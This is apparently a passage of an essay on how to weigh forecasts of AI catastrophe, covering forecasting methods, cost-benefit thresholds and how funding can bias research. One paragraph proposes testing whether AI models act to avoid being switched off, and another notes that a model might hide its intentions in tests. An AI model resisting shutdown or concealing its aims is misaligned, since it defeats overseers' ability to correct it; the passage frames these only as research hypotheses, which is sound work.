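Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasting AI existential risk as an academic exercise but object to governments relying on it. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so forecasters have to justify any probability that supports a restriction. They consider three ways to do this and think none works for extinction by AI.

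A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, known as a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

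Uniqueness is a matter of degree, and forecasters have done well on some events with few close precedents. Users of Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, and at 70% two weeks before the invasion. But Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, so they had more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. A better approach is to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, for each step in the argument. Security engineers have records of how often intruders get past barriers, and accident investigators know how often organisations miss warnings. These records can improve estimates of whether people would fail to stop a dangerous system. They help much less in predicting the goals of a system more capable than any yet built, which limits how reliable an estimate of the whole risk can be.

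The second way is to deduce the probability from a theory. This partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate what size of impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such estimates do not address loss of control.

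People can estimate the risk from an unprecedented technology by multiplying probability estimates for the separate steps that would lead to harm. Bates does something like this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and arrives at about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. He warns that an average misleads when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. A calculation like this makes the assumptions visible, so critics can challenge them one at a time, but the inputs are still guesses.

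That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on other questions makes it trustworthy here, and ask whether anyone would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that calibration describes a forecaster's whole set of forecasts, so it does not show that any single one is reliable. Forecasters also disagree enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of extinction risk among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

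Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring cannot expose people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always states it, but G never goes below 1%. Stating *p* when the truth is *q* worsens the Brier score a forecaster should expect by (*p* − *q*)², so if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's expected score per question is worse than F's by only

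$$\int_0^{0.01} (0.01 - q)^2\,dq = \frac{0.01^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck affects scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident of detecting that F is better.

This figure is so large because F and G answer different questions, and because 99% of the questions are about events on which they would agree. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 800 questions would be enough. About four of the events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply eight. So exaggeration of small risks can be detected with enough questions about rare events. It is still doubtful whether someone who is good at judging the risk of dam failures or coups is also good at judging the risk of extinction by AI.

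The host of the podcast Doom Debates quickly responded to the essay in the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which people express uncertain beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. This largely misses their point. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but deny that anyone has justified these particular ones well enough to impose costs on others. Someone who likes probabilities can hold that view too. For example, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that a 15% chance of AI catastrophe is a different kind of number from a bridge's chance of collapse, though its writer generally favours quantifying uncertainty.

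Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but it needs the same kind of support that they demand from others. They also list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the kind of people who take up forecasting, and deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might understate it. They justify this by saying that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom, but that doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

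### Claims that could turn out false

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the position of people who fear extinction from AI unscientific. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says the main answer he gets is that he can't prove extinction won't happen.

These are fair questions, and "you can't prove it won't happen" is a bad answer, since it applies equally to an alien invasion. But one observation rarely refutes a statement of probability. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and none occurs, the estimate may still have been right. Only a catastrophe would conclusively test a forecast of safety, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a warning. Engineers face the same difficulty with bridges, so they test the parts.

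The parts of the AI argument can be tested too. Researchers can give a model an ordinary task, tell it nothing about protecting itself, and see whether it takes steps to avoid being switched off, and whether this becomes more or less common as models improve. They can also hide a flaw in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it. Optimistic claims are just as testable. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to protect them from manipulative AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. An experimenter could have an AI system try to persuade volunteers of something false and give only half of them an assistant.

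Such tests are useful only if people decide beforehand what each result would mean. Let *H* be the claim that advanced AI will escape control, and *E* the result that a model behaves well in a test. A consistent listener's present belief is a weighted average of what the listener would believe after each result:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$$

If a model's bad behaviour should raise the listener's estimate of the danger, good behaviour must lower it, at least slightly. Some people who fear AI take bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding something. A model might hide its intentions, so a good result may lower the estimate only a little, but it should not raise it. Sceptics break the same rule when they count every failure as proof that a model understands nothing and explain away every success as memorisation.

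Andreessen does not apply his own test to his essay. He writes that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will, but he gives no observation that would show this is wrong. He also gives no date or probability for his promises about what AI will achieve. And the warnings do not depend on AI being alive. A chess program isn't alive, but it still makes moves that help it win and blocks moves that would stop it.

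### Which claim is extraordinary

Sceptics often add a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. As a rule about probability this is sound. An extraordinary claim is one that was very improbable before the evidence came in, and the evidence has to make up the difference:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

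Raising the probability of a claim from one in a thousand to 50% requires evidence that is about a thousand times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

People disagree about how believable the claim of AI catastrophe is at the outset. Humanity has survived every earlier technology that alarmed people, which makes extinction seem the extraordinary claim. However, no species has deliberately built something more capable than itself. If that happens, neither the prediction that everything will go well nor the prediction that it won't has a precedent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, calls the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative. In the same answer she doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which is also speculation about a system nobody has seen.

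Whether the warnings are extraordinary therefore depends largely on whether such systems will arrive. A sceptic who thinks they won't, or that they are a long way off, can consistently call the warnings extraordinary. Andreessen can't do so as easily, because he expects AI to be much better than people at anything they do with their intelligence, and mentions curing all diseases and travelling between the stars. He and the people he calls cultists make the same extraordinary claim about capability, but disagree about what would follow.

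*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using language models to extract and compare the reasoning of optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides rarely differed about present facts, and their differences over extinction were mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software with no bugs for a century or more. Each extends a pattern from ordinary technology to a case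 that may not fit it, so both bear some of the burden of proof.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A government does not have to believe that a catastrophe is likely before it acts, just as a homeowner does not have to expect a fire before buying insurance. The evidence it needs depends on what the action would cost and achieve. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *e* of a risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p* without the precaution, the precaution prevents an expected loss of *peL*. It pays when that exceeds *C*, or in other words when

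$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

If a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000 units, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. The tournament's median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of 0.38 units at the superforecasters' estimate, which is less than its cost, and 3 units at the experts' estimate, which is three times its cost.

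The two groups would agree about many other measures. If the precaution removed half the risk for the same price, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and both groups should support it. If it removed only a fiftieth of it, the threshold would rise to 5% and both should oppose it. So when evidence about the danger cannot settle a dispute, evidence about whether the measure works sometimes can.

One objection is that the inputs are invented. The effectiveness of a precaution is especially hard to estimate, as another reader explained in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Nobody causes asteroid impacts, so a scientist can estimate the risk if people do nothing, and then how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable to sell them. A new rule would reduce the risk only to the extent that it made them do more. This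 is a good reason not to trust any single answer from the formula, but the formula is still useful for finding out what somebody must be assuming. A person who accepts a 3% risk but opposes the precaution in the example must think that it costs more or achieves less than stated, or that the loss would be smaller, and can then give reasons.

Uncertainty about the inputs isn't automatically a reason for inaction either. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, well above the threshold, although the legislator thinks the risk is probably far below it. As Bates warns, an average can misrepresent the most likely case, but the average is what matters for a decision of this kind.

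A second objection is that the formula ignores AI's benefits, but this is easy to correct by counting lost benefits as part of the cost. If delaying medical advances added 9 units to the cost in the example, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting development would make extinction more likely, *e* is negative and no estimate of the danger could justify the restriction. They favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. Such measures have no net cost, so their threshold is zero and people can support them without agreeing on a probability.

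The third objection concerns tiny probabilities of huge losses. If *L* includes everyone who might ever live, it could be a million times larger, and the threshold in the example would fall from 1% to one in 100 million. Almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster would then seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any sacrifice. This is a serious problem for anyone whose case depends on such a large *L*, but much less of one for someone who counts only people alive today and thinks the risk is a few per cent, since governments routinely prepare for less likely events.

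The formula also leaves out fairness. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people who want to restrict others owe them a justification. But a company that builds a system it considers dangerous also owes a justification to the people it puts at risk without their consent, because they can reasonably reject the belief that the system is safe.

### What Rutherford's mistake proves

People who fear AI often bring up Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times. By his own account, he was annoyed, and while crossing a London street he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists in Chicago produced one nine years later.

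Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power shows that the leading expert in a field can be wrong about what is impossible, even on a matter close to his own work. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, the particle that makes the chain reaction possible, in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Rutherford had decades of feedback on experiments with atoms but none on predictions about future sources of power, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition, which concerns feedback, would have been a reason for caution. LeCun's confidence is therefore not proof that AI is safe.

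But using Rutherford's mistake as evidence against expert dismissals would require knowing how often such dismissals fail, and a single famous case can't show that. People remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and forget the many physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and fusion power stations still don't exist.

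Rutherford dismissed atomic power because, he said, bombarding atoms was a very inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about the methods he knew. Because his reason was specific, Szilard could see that an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one would overcome this inefficiency.

### Standards for both sides

A listener who can't assess the technical arguments can still check whether a speaker has met certain standards, which apply equally to predictions of catastrophe and of safety.

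- The speaker should state a mechanism, with each step spelled out. People often leave steps out. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left about a third of their causal premises unspoken. To get a mechanism from an optimist, a listener can borrow a method that Klein devised for project teams, who imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and write down why.
- The prediction should have a date and a clearly defined outcome. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast and thought it meant little for policy.
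- There should be a probability, preferably a range, with the assumptions behind it. A number alone can mislead. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But "negligible" and "a real possibility" are even vaguer, and nobody can score them.
- The speaker should name an observation that would change his or her mind, and by roughly how much. A person who fears AI might promise to halve an estimate if models became much more capable over three years and never resisted correction in tests that outsiders could repeat. A sceptic might promise to double one if they often did.
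- The speaker should keep a public record of past errors. The AI Futures Project's review of its own 2025 predictions is an example, though an independent grader would be better.

Someone who fails several of these tests gives a listener less reason to defer, but may still be right. In 1933 Szilard had a mechanism, but he could not have given a date and did not yet know which element would work.

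## How funding can bias a field

Speakers who meet such standards may still owe their prominence to whoever funded their work. Money can change what a field believes without anyone being dishonest, though people tend to picture bribery, in which a sponsor pays an expert to say what the sponsor wants to hear. A charge of bias is therefore hard to assess until the accuser explains how the funding caused it.

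### Four mechanisms

A sponsor can pay for a conclusion. The epidemiologist David Michaels, in remarks published by the US National Academies, describes "product defense" firms that produce documents that make claims without evidence. A sponsor can also get the conclusion it wants without telling anyone what to write, by funding several honest studies and publishing only those that favor it. The sign of funding bias is that the sponsor's identity predicts the result and the sponsor controls what gets published.

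Motivated reasoning affects people who believe they are being honest. Someone with a stake in the answer accepts welcome evidence quickly and looks hard for flaws in the rest. Signs of this include an opinion that shifts after the money arrives and a conclusion that goes further than the results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports a possible example in animal experiments on cholesterol drugs. The studies without company money measured larger benefits, but the company-sponsored ones more often reached conclusions that favoured the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance, and deliberate spin would look the same as self-deception.

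Funders also choose which questions researchers study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis by Fabbri and colleagues of projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% examined lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% examined highly processed food. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction", and notes that companies often use it to shift the blame for harm from a product's design to its users. Even if every study is correct, a sign of this bias is a gap in the literature where the answers would be inconvenient for the funder. An AI company could create such a gap by funding only research on criminals who misuse chatbots, and a foundation that fears human extinction could create one by neglecting all other topics.

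Funders can shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to support. This selection is the hardest of these mechanisms to spot because nothing about any individual recipient looks wrong. The sign of it is that recipients already agreed with the funder, while people who disagree are scarce or lose their support. Recipients who say they held their views long before anyone paid them therefore have a good answer to a charge of corruption, but not to one of selection.

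### Selection without corruption

Suppose ten sincere researchers estimate the risk of some catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5%. A worried funder pays the five with the highest estimates to work on the subject full time, and the other five drift into other work. The median among those who remain is 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A funder who preferred reassurance could have paid the five with the lowest estimates and brought the median down to 2%.

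If the other five stay but each publishes half as many papers as a researcher with a grant, the median estimate across all the papers is still 10%. Even a careful survey of the literature would report that figure.

Holman and Bruner (2017) trace a medical disaster to this mechanism in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Because an irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, cardiologists in the 1970s hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that steadied the heartbeat. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could threaten patients' lives. His group judged the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

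Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his methods after taking company money. But the money let him and others with similar views publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on advisory panels. Their quick measure became the standard one, even among researchers with no company funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

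A doubter could reply that the money must have influenced these researchers unconsciously. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which that is impossible. Twenty researchers choose repeatedly between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each runs trials of whichever treatment seems better so far, and updates by Bayes's rule on the results, including those of colleagues. Their methods differ, so one researcher's way of measuring success may flatter the worse treatment and another's may not. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher. If researcher *k* runs $E_k$ trials per round, the chance that the newcomer copies *k* is

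$$\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}$$

where the sum covers everyone the newcomer could copy. The company's only role is to pay for extra trials by researchers whose methods flatter its product by more than a set amount. Researchers start with an average of 75 trials per round. Suppose that five of 20 possible teachers qualify, and that the company gives each of them 100 more. Those five now run 875 of the 2,000 trials, so the newcomer has about a 44% chance of learning from one of them, up from 25%.

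The more the company paid in the simulation, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. The funding had this effect only when researchers' methods differed, because otherwise the company had no reason to fund one researcher over another. Differences in method made the community less reliable even without the company, so the money made an existing weakness worse. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which Bruner wrote with James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor, adds that a company can strengthen the effect by publicising its chosen researchers' favourable results.

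A simulation can show that selection alone can mislead a field of honest researchers, but not how often it does. A trial that counted deaths eventually corrected the error about the heart drugs, and several researchers with company funding helped to lead that trial. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so if selection has distorted opinion about AI risk, in either direction, the distortion could last much longer.

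### Measurements from medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of funding most thoroughly in medicine, where thousands of similar studies have different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

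Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that the product worked, the first ratio would mean that about 64% of sponsored ones did. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. The usual checks on trial quality did not explain any of these differences, since sponsored trials did about as well as others on most checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

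*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that, across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved. The paper also found that companies sponsor trials of better drugs and test them against weaker competitors. To remove these effects, it compared trials of exactly the same drugs with different sponsors. For instance, the antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in just one of the three trials with other funding.

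Most of that gap seems to come from trials that were never published. Oostrom estimates that if sponsors had run four trials for every one in her data, unpublished results would account for about 90% of the effect. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on the missing trials resembling the unpublished ones she could find.

Other comparisons of similar trials have found less. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined data on 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant overall link between company funding and larger effects. But in trials that the company could influence, the benefit was exaggerated by about 12% on average. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a larger project by an overlapping team in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated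 Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Roughly a fifth of that project's data gave a preliminary figure of about 10%.

The effect was far larger in the dispute over passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. That figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10% of independent reviews had found no harm, about 91% of the industry-linked ones would have. The study's design cannot show whether tobacco companies bought these conclusions or sought out authors who already held them.

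One likely reason for the difference is that a randomised trial leaves fairly little room for judgement, whereas a reviewer decides which studies to include, how much to trust each one and how to combine them. Arguments about AI catastrophe are more like reviews, because they combine scattered evidence with a good deal of judgement. The modest figures from drug trials may therefore understate how much money could distort opinion about AI, but nobody has measured that distortion.

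### What the remedies fix

Readers can use funding disclosures to decide whose work to question. About three-quarters of the passive-smoking reviews did not say who had paid for them, so most readers had no way to take the funding into account. But disclosure does not remove the bias. Most reports of clinical trials now declare their funding, and analysts have still found differences between sponsored and independent trials. Disclosure helps even less when the bias comes from which researchers the funder chose, because each recipient's statement can be complete and accurate. To detect that bias, an outsider would need to know whom the funder turned down and what those people thought.

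In medicine, preregistration means publicly recording a trial's plan before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or change the question afterwards. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a suspicious jump in the number of results at the usual threshold for statistical significance among drug trials that were not preregistered. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration, and that it was smaller among preregistered trials. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so preregistration may not explain the whole decline. Preregistration also works only if someone follows up on the registered trials. Of 163 preregistered antidepressant trials that Oostrom checked, only 23% had results in her data.

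AI researchers can preregister an experiment on a model, but they can't preregister an opinion about extinction in the same way. A dated forecast with a probability serves some of the same purpose. Preregistration doesn't change who gets funded or which questions they ask.

Holman and Bruner found that independent funding can worsen the bias caused by selection. They added a public agency to their simulation, which supported the most productive researchers. Many were productive because the company was already paying them, so public money reinforced the company's choice. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in assessing applicants. This result also comes from a simulation, but many of the real heart-drug researchers with company money also held public grants.

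### How far an interest should lower trust

How much a statement should count as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that someone would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the chance if the claim is false. This ratio is the first fraction in Goldman's formula for agreement, and a listener multiplies the odds of the claim by it. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert has an 80% chance of asserting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The ratio is 4, so the expert's assertion raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to about 31%. An expert who profits from the claim might have a 95% chance of asserting it if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. That ratio is only about 1.19, so the assertion raises the probability to about 12%.

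These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any speaker on AI. But they show that an interest weakens testimony without reversing it. The probability would fall below 10% only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning the speaker was more likely to make the claim if it was false than if it was true.

When a funder chooses which researchers to support, readers need to consider how the group was chosen as well as whether each member is credible. Each of the five researchers in the earlier example may be sincere and well informed. But if the funder could have found five worried researchers whether or not the danger was real, the listener learns very little from their agreement. The same is true of five reassuring researchers whom a company has picked.

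A financial interest also does not by itself invalidate an argument or dataset that readers can check. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, argue that company money alone should not lower a study's rating for risk of bias. This is reasonable when readers can inspect everything that matters. But the Cochrane review found a bias that standard inspections miss, and Oostrom's work suggests why. A reader can examine a published trial in detail and still know nothing about other trials that the company never published.

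### When everyone takes money from someone

Everyone takes money from someone, as people often point out in reply to accusations about funding, but their interests aren't equal. University scientists need grants, charities need donors, and independent critics may need to sell books. Listeners can compare these interests by the size of the stake, which conclusion it favors, how far the person depends on one source, and whether others can check the work.

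People have more reason to distort a result when they have more money at stake. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with more prescriptions, although the exaggerated results may have increased sales. A founder's shares in an AI company are a much larger stake than the $50 that AI Impacts pays its survey respondents.

To bias a result, a stake also has to favour one answer over the other. Oostrom points out that academics benefit from striking findings, but in a trial of two drugs that incentive applies to both. A manufacturer gains only if its own drug wins. The sponsorship effect was 83% when she compared trials by companies with opposing interests, and 39% when she compared company trials with unsponsored ones. In the AI dispute, the direction is sometimes unclear, since a warning might make a company's product look impressive or prompt regulation. Anyone alleging bias should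 therefore be able to say which answer the money favours, and why.

Someone with a single funder has more to lose by disagreeing, as Winkle discovered. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Dependence may not fully explain this difference, because companies may prefer to pay alone for trials they expect to succeed. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of drinks research in which none of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding found an unfavourable effect, compared with 7 of the 19 others. Several funders offer less protection if they all favour the same opinions.

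Whether others can check the work often matters most, because checking can reduce the need to trust the person who did it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes an early fear among social media researchers that a privileged few would publish papers nobody else could replicate, because the papers relied on companies' private data. Research on AI models that only their makers can examine has the same problem. But when an AI company's employee publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, the result requires less trust than an unpaid commentator's unsupported claim that AI is safe or unsafe.

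## Philanthropic money behind those who warn

Most organisations that study or warn about AI catastrophe are nonprofits, and a few wealthy donors supply much of their money. Some of those donors have also invested in Anthropic. Critics on the left and the right say the money explains the warnings, and in September 2026 allies of President Trump turned that argument into a political campaign.

### Who pays

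Coefficient Giving is the largest of these donors. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts its giving since 2014 at about $7 billion. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health, including malaria prevention and clean water. But AI safety is a small field, so even a modest part of that budget has a large effect on it.

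The table shows some of Coefficient's grants to organisations that work on AI. The figures come from The Next Web, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* and Epoch AI's *Funders*.

| Recipient | Work | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Technology policy | $55 million by 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
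| Redwood Research | Methods of controlling AI systems | $36.6 million in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts on AI progress | At least $34.6 million in five grants |
| OpenAI | AI development | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND | Policy research | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | $5.2 million in 2022 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Fellowships for reporters | $3.7 million in two grants |
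| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Fellowships in government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million in 2022 |

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to similar organisations. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. Most of its money came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Longview Philanthropy pools money from several donors. According to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, it once received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

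Some recipients depend on one donor much more than others do. Redwood relies heavily on Coefficient, while METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has many supporters. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a joint funding initiative. METR also thanks large general foundations such as Pew and Packard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview, and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months.

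### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and estimates that the shares were worth $500 million that November. Tuna said the couple wanted to put any large return into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". According to Protos, Forbes later estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so the stake could be worth up to $7.7 billion.

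The transfer means the couple will not profit personally, but their philanthropy is not independent of Anthropic, because a higher share price now leaves more money for grants.

Anthropic's staff may soon be much larger donors. The company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at about $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. At the May valuation, the same shares would be worth about two and a half times as much. Transformer expects effective altruism to strongly influence where this money goes. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web warns that if AI shares collapsed, the money for checking AI companies would shrink,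 perhaps just when they most needed checking.

A stake like this could give a funder conflicting incentives. The funder could gain from warnings if these make Anthropic's products seem powerful or lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Critics call the second possibility regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. But the funder could also gain from silence, because a slowdown would delay Anthropic's products and might lower its value before it lists its shares, so a foundation that cared only about the share price might well prefer to fund reassurance.

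The stake could also encourage leniency towards Anthropic in particular, because a damaging report about the company could cost the foundation money. Moskovitz and Tuna own no shares in OpenAI, so a damaging report about it would not have that effect. This version of the charge is the easiest to test, because if it is correct, grantees will treat the two companies differently.

How much pressure a grantee would feel depends on how much of its budget is at risk. Suppose a funder provides a share *g* of the grantee's budget, holds a share *a* of its own assets in one company, and cuts all its grants in proportion when its assets fall. If the company's shares lose a fraction *x* of their value, the grantee's budget falls by

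$$g \times a \times x$$

If the funder provides 80% of the grantee's budget and has 40% of its assets in the company, the grantee loses 16% of its budget when the share price halves. If the funder provides only 10%, the grantee loses 2%. A grantee could still worry about offending the funder, but that pressure comes from depending on one donor, whatever the donor owns.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

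In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Coefficient funded them through the Horizon Institute, which it had effectively created the year before. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. They also feared the fellows would promote licences for advanced AI, which could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

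Politico had good evidence of ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. The funder had given OpenAI $30 million, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario. A document from August 2022 said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page on the programme no longer included the wording about shared interests.

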